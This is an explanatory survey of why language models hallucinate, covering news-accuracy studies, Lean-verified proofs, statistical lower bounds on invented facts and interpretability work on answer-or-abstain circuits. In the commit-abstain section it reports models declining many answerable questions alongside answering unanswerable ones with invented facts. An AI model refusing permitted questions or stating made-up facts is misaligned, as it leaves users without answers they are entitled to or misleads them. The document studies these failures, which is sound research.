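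Mistakes can also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, probably because the model reads its own earlier answers along with each new question. For programming, error rates instead fell over the conversation, as users' requests became narrower.

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of how the assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries each asked a set of 30 questions, and that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), journalists at the broadcasters judged the answers, which covered 14 languages.

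The 45% includes problems other than false statements. Gemini did worst, with "significant issues" in 76% of its answers. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post that quotes the findings, attributes this largely to poor sourcing. The BBC's smaller study, published in February 2025, had found problems in 51% of answers but clear factual errors in only about a fifth. The fall from 51% to 45% may not reflect better assistants, since the later study covered many more countries and languages. The judges worked for news organizations, which have a stake in how assistants treat their reporting, though their jobs also make them well placed to notice misquotations.

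In 2026, Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple factual ones to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented out-of-date information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few were inconsistent from one day to the next, which a single round of questions would not have revealed.

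These results look better than those of Full Fact's August test, in which several models repeated false claims. The questions may explain the difference. A model can find official pages about voter ID rules, but the only text about a day-old fake image may be the false story.

These rates are not interchangeable. OpenAI counted wrong claims in ordinary conversations, Fan and colleagues counted claims without proper support in answers to deliberately hard questions, and the broadcasters counted answers with at least one significant fault.

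### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. A formal proof sets out every step in a language a computer can read, such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. Suppose a proof uses the equation (a − b)² = a² − 2ab − b², where the last sign should be a plus. With a = 3 and b = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. A reader might miss this error in a long proof, but the program will reject the step.

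The program checks a proof the same way however it was found. A model can try thousands of wrong steps, because only steps that pass the check stay in the finished proof. This helps explain how models that still get facts wrong can do reliable mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November,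 which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what they intend. If someone writes a weaker claim by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so experts can read them closely.

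Only some of OpenAI's mathematics papers have this protection. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers have to check the remaining papers, roughly 400, in the traditional way.

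Running a program can expose some of a model's mistakes. One of Fan and colleagues' examples is an invented function, "dataframe", attributed to the popular Python package numpy. Running the program reveals the mistake at once, because numpy has no such function. But a program can run without errors and still not do what the user wanted. When a computer can mark the result, developers can also use the mark as a reward in training, which a later section covers.

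Most factual claims have no checker of this kind. Kalai's birthday doesn't follow from any axioms. To check it, someone needs a record, a reason to trust the record, and some assurance that it refers to the right Kalai. Lean could verify that a person born in autumn was not born on 3 July, but it could not find out when the person was born. Rules about voter ID are even harder to check, because they differ between places and governments can change them.

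## Why next-word training leaves models guessing at rare facts, 2022 to 2026

A model without search can reliably give someone's birthday only if the date was in its training text, and a single mention is often not enough. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents relevant to each. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

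The count of relevant documents was rough. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about ten, and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

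People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, but barely changed where only a few had been, because the first model had already done badly on those questions. This is good evidence that repetition itself helps a model learn a fact.

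Accuracy improved slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, and a similar calculation for TruthfulQA was out of date within a few years, so neither figure is a reliable forecast. Collecting text from more sources seemed unlikely to help, because five separately collected datasets covered the same facts with very similar relative frequency. Giving the model three Wikipedia paragraphs along with the question worked better, especially for rare facts.

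These results show that models lack rare facts. They don't explain why a model that lacks a fact makes one up.

### A lower limit on invented facts

Kalai and Vempala offered an explanation based on posts about everyday events, such as one reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning nobody can work them out from other facts. But anyone who has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it anywhere.

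A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to lunches it has never read about, just as it does to possible birthdays for a stranger. Nearly all of those lunches never happened, so some of the posts it generates will be false.

To calculate how often this happens, Kalai and Vempala assumed that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assumed that, after training, all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For at least 99% of possible training sets, they proved that:

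hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate is the fraction of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the data. Suppose ten sentences give people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different private person's. The singleton rate is two of the ten sentences, or 20%, even though two of the four people appear only once.

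Facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often a model will face facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species. To estimate the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species, the collector can treat each of the 100 in turn as the last one caught. It would have been a new species in 20 cases, so the estimate is 20%. In the same way, if 20% of training examples state a one-off fact, then about 20% of future examples will state a fact the model has never seen. Even a model that learned every one-off fact perfectly would still have to guess at these unseen facts.

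Kalai and Vempala imagined that half of all posts about lunch might appear only once in the training data, in which case a well-calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Their lower bound on how often a model invents facts is much less useful for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so one term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, from the share of facts that appear only once. If that share is below 82%, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. The bound also did not account for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

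### Using a model to classify statements

A more general result followed in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared generating statements with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test made up of plausible statements. Half of them are valid, drawn at random with the frequencies they have in the source of the training text, and half are errors, each equally likely to come up. Any language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, software marks a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Theorem 1 links the test result to what the model generates:

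G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

- G is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- M is the misclassification rate, or the share of test statements that the model puts in the wrong class.
- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of errors. The bars mean the number of statements in each set.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The model gives them a certain total probability, and they have another total probability in the source of the training text. The gap between the two totals is δ.

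The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to make even more errors if its training text contains some.

The proof deals separately with errors the model accepts and valid statements it rejects. Half the test consists of errors, weighted equally, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts an error only if it assigns that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's share of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to G as to M.

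Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the source text. They make up 15% of the test, because only half the test consists of valid statements. The model must put at least 30% minus δ of its probability on statements it rejects. Hardly any of that can go to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the error rate is again at least twice the misclassification rate, minus the two correction terms, δ and |V|/|E|.

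A stranger's birthday shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it rejects them all and δ is zero. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so M is 0.5. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

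The proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues made this point in the preprint because people often blame hallucination on a model starting a sentence it has no good way to finish, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". A model that produced whole documents at once would hallucinate too if it matched the training text equally well.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

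Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, for the same reason that it pushes a model towards the real frequency of a myth about mirrors. This matters because the theorem would be weak if δ were usually large.

Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on statements above the threshold, but those statements make up only 60% of the source text. Then δ is 0.1. Scaling those probabilities down to a total of 60%, and the others up to 40%, would lower the average −ln p penalty, which training is designed to reduce, by about 0.02 per statement. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty at the start of this scaling has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, training can still lower the penalty, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

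This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares totals at only one threshold. Pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions, which fits the argument, although that test measured its confidence in lettered options, not δ.

A model can also be honest about its uncertainty and still have a large δ. Suppose "I don't know" counts as a valid answer to the question about the stranger's birthday, but the source text always gives the date. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. But it puts all its probability on a response that the source text never contains, so δ is 1 and the theorem's lower limit on errors falls below zero. The model describes its own knowledge correctly even though it is badly calibrated to the text. Post-training can move a model in this direction, although "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common tests reward guessing instead.

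### How many birthdays a model gets wrong

Theorem 3 applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so learning Einstein's birthday gives no clue to anyone else's. A training example either states the answer or abstains. With a probability of at least 99%:

G ≥ S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

S is the singleton rate, not counting examples that abstain. N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions.

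The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives this from the classification test. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model's classification of each date cannot depend on which date is true, so on average it misclassifies half of the test statements about such people. Doubling that half gives the full share of examples about unseen birthdays, which S estimates. The second term contains a 2 because each question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know".

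Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples state a birthday that appears only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. There are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146.

0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.180

The model will therefore give a false date in at least about 18% of its responses. The article's plain-language version gives "at least 20%" and leaves out the correction terms. These terms matter more when there is less data. With a million examples, the lower limit drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero and gives no information.

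A second part of the theorem shows that the minimum error rate can't be much higher than 18%. A simple program can memorize every date in its training data and choose evenly among the 365 dates for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, and in this example its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Both figures are averages over all questions, including those about celebrities, weighted by how often each appears in the training data. The program gets every celebrity's birthday right if the date was in that data, so all its errors concern people whose birthdays were missing from it.

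Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. If 30% of the examples about unseen people are "I don't know" answers, the same program gives that answer about them 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%. It matches the rate in the training data instead of abstaining whenever it lacks the answer.

Theorem 3 gives only a lower limit on errors, and a low singleton rate makes it uninformative. Most country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so the theorem predicts no errors about them, and models seldom make any. The theorem also assumes that users ask the same questions that appear in the training data, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But real facts are often partly predictable, which could mean fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat much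 the same lunch every day, whose habits a model could learn.

### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough to train under controlled conditions. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026.

They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers set the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated, while keeping the number of training statements at 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration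 also rose.

Next, they trained versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. They also tested the theory's claim that worse calibration can mean fewer hallucinations. Late in training a small T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model had become overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generated them more often and made fewer guesses.

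GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current assistants, behaved differently. Repeating examples late in training made it hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%. Developers therefore can't use the theory to determine when to repeat data or how much it will help.

Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and don't strictly test the inequality, because the exact relationship varied widely between models and datasets. Their reviewers were "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was expert but not very independent. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect in small models with artificial data, but they don't show what share of a current assistant's errors comes from one-off facts.

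### Letter counting and invented references

Some errors concern things a model could have learned. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although counting letters follows a simple rule. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 spelled out the word, checked each letter and reached the right count. Assuming the two models had similar training data, V3 erred because it handled the task poorly rather than because it lacked a fact.

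Theorem 1 covers these errors too, because a model that is unsuited to a pattern will also misclassify statements that depend on it. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Suppose one has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind". It can use only the words "out of", so its probabilities for the next word are the same in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that can also use the earlier "She" or "He" does not have this limitation.

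Invented references are harder to explain. Authors want their work noticed, so a paper's title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2025, for instance, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.

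Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. This is plausible and fits *HalluHard*'s finding that models with search mostly stop inventing papers. But neither the 2024 nor the 2026 article tests the idea, and the theorems don't predict how often such errors occur.

The preprint lists further causes. Training text contains falsehoods, and some questions look different from anything in it. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may give the wrong answer because most similar questions it has seen compare things of different weight. Some problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, may need more computation than any model can do, but a model can still say it doesn't know the answer.

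### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claimed more broadly that no computable language model can avoid hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver. Their proof uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Put every model in a numbered list, and every possible question in another. Then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

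| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| "True" answer | no | no | yes |

Each model answers at least one question wrong, the one with the same number as the model. The full argument also covers every stage of each model's training, so more data doesn't help. In a stronger version, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

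The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers as whatever contradicts the models. Real birthdays don't depend on a model's answers, so the proof can't show how often a model will get them wrong. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if it gives even one wrong output. Even infinitely many errors can be rare. For example, a program that failed only on questions 1, 10, 100 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes possible errors from frequent ones, and argues that this kind of inevitability can't explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

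Abstention is a further difficulty because the formal definition requires a model to reproduce the one correct output for every input, so "I don't know" would count as a hallucination. But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also note that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets outside knowledge, for example from a search engine.

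In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers some questions and never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. The system is too limited to be a useful assistant, but it disproves the claim that any system that answers questions must state falsehoods. How much a system can answer before it starts making errors is still an open question.

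### Validity and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied a version of that problem. In their setup, a model sees more and more examples from an unknown set of valid statements and has to generate new ones. The model is consistent if it eventually generates only valid statements, and it has breadth if it can eventually generate every valid statement it hasn't seen. A model that only printed "I am a language model" would make no errors but have no breadth.

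A puzzle with whole numbers shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose that either every whole number is valid or all but one are. A model sees valid numbers in no particular order, and eventually it has seen most of the numbers up to 1,000, but not 17. That number could be the invalid one, or it could be valid but rare. Other numbers are missing too, and some always will be, however many examples the model sees.

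The model can limit its errors by outputting only numbers larger than any it has seen. Once the examples have passed the invalid number, it will make no more mistakes, but it will never fill the gaps left by smaller numbers the examples skipped. If it fills all the gaps, it gains breadth but may include the invalid number.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting collections of possible languages, no model in a broad class can be consistent, producing only valid statements, and also be able to produce every valid statement. The class includes models that generate one token at a time. Consistency alone is possible for any collection that can be put in a numbered list. Allowing the model to miss a limited number of valid statements doesn't generally remove the conflict, at least for models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

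By this standard, however, a model fails if it can generate even one invalid statement, no matter how unlikely. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the standard by allowing a fixed rate of errors. It proves that for every rate there is some collection of languages that a program can generate at that rate but not at a lower one. The result doesn't show which rate applies to English or to a list of birthdays. The paper also points out that most work in this field ignores limits on computing power.

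Users also don't need full breadth from an assistant, though they would like it to answer as many questions as possible. If it declines to give a stranger's birthday, it gives up some breadth but stays consistent, in the theory's terms, because it has stated nothing false.

Training only on true text is part of the difficulty. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if a model also sees invalid statements labeled as invalid, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any collection that can be put in a numbered list. In the puzzle, the model could fill every gap once someone told it that 17 was the invalid number. They suggest that feedback in post-training, where people or programs mark some answers as wrong, could have a similar effect.

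## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact, 2024 to 2026

The theory explains why a model that matches its training text will invent facts it never learned, but not why the same assistant invents an answer to one question and replies "I don't know" to another. Since 2024, researchers have looked for the cause in the numbers a model calculates between reading a question and producing the first word of its answer.

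### Finding a signal and testing whether it matters

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and others called MLPs process each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

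The simplest way to look for information in a hidden state is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labeled examples. A researcher records the hidden state at the end of each of several hundred questions and notes whether the model then declined or answered incorrectly. The probe learns to predict the outcome from the hidden state. If it predicts well on new questions, the hidden state contained that information before the model began to answer.

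But a probe may succeed by detecting a simple feature of the question, such as a year. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, checked for this by training other classifiers on the question's wording, subject and other features. The probe outperformed the best of these classifiers at predicting whether a model would decline or answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The 2.2-point gap for Llama 3.2 3B could be due to chance. Predicting whether an answer would be right was harder, and Qwen's hidden state added about three points at most.

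A probe can find only what the researcher chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one by reading the passages in which it is active. One feature in a Gemma model, for example, is active in news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

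Neither method shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers add more of a feature to the hidden state, remove it, or switch off the component that produces it, and see whether the answer changes. They repeat the test with random features to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

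In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on known names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished known names from unknown ones across all four kinds. Such features were clearest in the middle layers.

The team then asked the assistant version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them. The same change could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the model's ability to produce the "unknown" feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

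The autoencoders came from the pretrained version of Gemma, which had no training in declining questions, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The signal also affects recall, because certain attention heads that fetch facts from a name's hidden state draw on the name less when the "unknown" feature is active.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features affected its answer only a little. A signal can thus influence whether a model declines to answer without making it good at reporting what it knows.

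### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

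To see why, the team used 30 million features to build an approximation of the model that was easier to read. They traced which features led to the first word of the reply, then tested the result by intervening in the real model. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user addressed the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

With Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the team activated those features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When the team suppressed them in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes began its answer with words such as "Hypothetical".

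This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the team, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name one.

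For Batson, none of the "known" features was active, so nothing suppressed the default refusal. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess. When the team turned the "known" features down far enough, the model declined to answer. When the team turned them up for Batson, the model invented an answer.

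This may help explain why models invent references to work by well-known authors. The signal responds to the author's name, but the question is about a title.

But the evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they report are the successes. They often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to affect the answer. Activating the "unknown name" features also failed to make the model decline the Jordan question, so the mechanism they found explains only part of the behavior.

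### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer in ten open assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half of them unanswerable.

They first collected 17 tokens that typically open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". For each question, they then compared the scores the model gave to its possible first tokens:

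margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is more likely to answer than abstain. If the margin is m, the answering token is eᵐ times as probable as the abstaining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made answering about 26 times as probable as abstaining. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

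Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions. Given one question of each kind, the margin ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. But it still favored answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards declining many questions that they should have answered. These are the averages for the ten models:

| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable | Unanswerable but answered | Answerable but declined |
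|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage doesn't give the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the necessary documents is missing | 10% | 42% |

To find the components behind the decision, the team gave each of the most promising ones in every model an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). A learning algorithm chose settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The team then pushed all the settings towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. The components whose settings resisted the push made up the circuit, which contained 5.2% of all components in the median model.

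Components that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that promoted abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the running total of contributions increasingly favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up declining. The total then dropped sharply if the model declined, but if the model answered, it kept rising for longer and then fell too little to prevent an answer.

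The later correction also seems weak. Tripling the output of the abstaining components cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. With a thousandfold increase, models still answered about 26% of unanswerable questions. The same increase in the output of the answering components cut the share of answerable questions they declined to below 1%.

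But the method assigns the two labels by whether a component raises the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering in both cases.

Unexpectedly, switching off the answering components turned refusals into answers on 31.7% of the test questions, and answers into refusals on only 3.4%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but it is more complicated than one group of components promoting answers and another opposing them.

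The team also used the circuit to decide when the model should answer. They trained a small neural network on each component's contribution, and its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Mistaken refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, which is good evidence that the circuit carries useful information. Semantic entropy, which compares several answers to the same question, was right only 55% of the time.

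Most of the gain came from KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. On the other two datasets it rose by seven or eight points. KUQ includes questions on topics such as future events and unsolved problems, which a classifier might recognize from the wording alone. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because none of the eight methods compared used only the question's text. On two further datasets that were not used to train the network, the average gain was 6.9 points.

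One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered that data sharing and patient engagement could. Its margin was 7.94. A single MLP in layer 19 contributed 8.27, and without that contribution the margin would have been slightly below zero. The trained network estimated an 8.9% chance that the question was answerable and declined to answer.

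In the paper's other worked case, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B answered that Labour's did not. This is true according to the passage, but it counts as a failure because the dataset marks the question as unanswerable. The 27% is therefore the rate of failing to abstain, and some of those answers may contain no false statement.

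### Training on new facts

Developers often train a finished model further, for instance to update its knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested how this affects the knowledge a model already has. They trained models on closed-book questions and varied the share of examples whose answers were new to the model.

The models learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Gekhman and colleagues argue that this supports the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them to use those facts.

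*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two explanations from other researchers. In the first, a model learns a style of answering from the unfamiliar questions in its new training data, then uses that style for other unfamiliar questions. In the second, learning an answer also makes that answer more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned the name of a small town's mayor might start giving that name as the mayor of other towns.

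*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's judgment of its own knowledge keeps up with such training. In psychology, "feeling of knowing" is a person's sense that they could answer a question. For a similar measure in models, the team asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They scored this measure by how well it ranked questions the model got right above those it got wrong, where 0.5 is again chance.

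The table shows accuracy before and after training on facts, and the self-judgment score before that training, after it, and after further training on the yes-or-no judgment:

| Model | Accuracy | Self-judgment before | After facts | After judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
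| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Training on facts made all seven models more accurate but made six of them worse at predicting their own success. Most of the declines were small, and the two smallest models had already been close to chance. Only Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly all of this ability. Training the models to predict their own success raised every model's prediction score above its starting level while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

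The location of the signal may explain why a model's factual knowledge and its yes-or-no judgment can differ. The team scrambled the name in a question, then restored the model's original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the judgment. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the most important layers were about two-thirds of the way through, whereas earlier research had placed stored facts about a third of the way through. Training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgment mostly changed the late ones.

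In another experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but the training damaged the model's existing knowledge and its self-judgment. Accuracy on new questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%, and self-judgment fell from 0.688 to 0.519.

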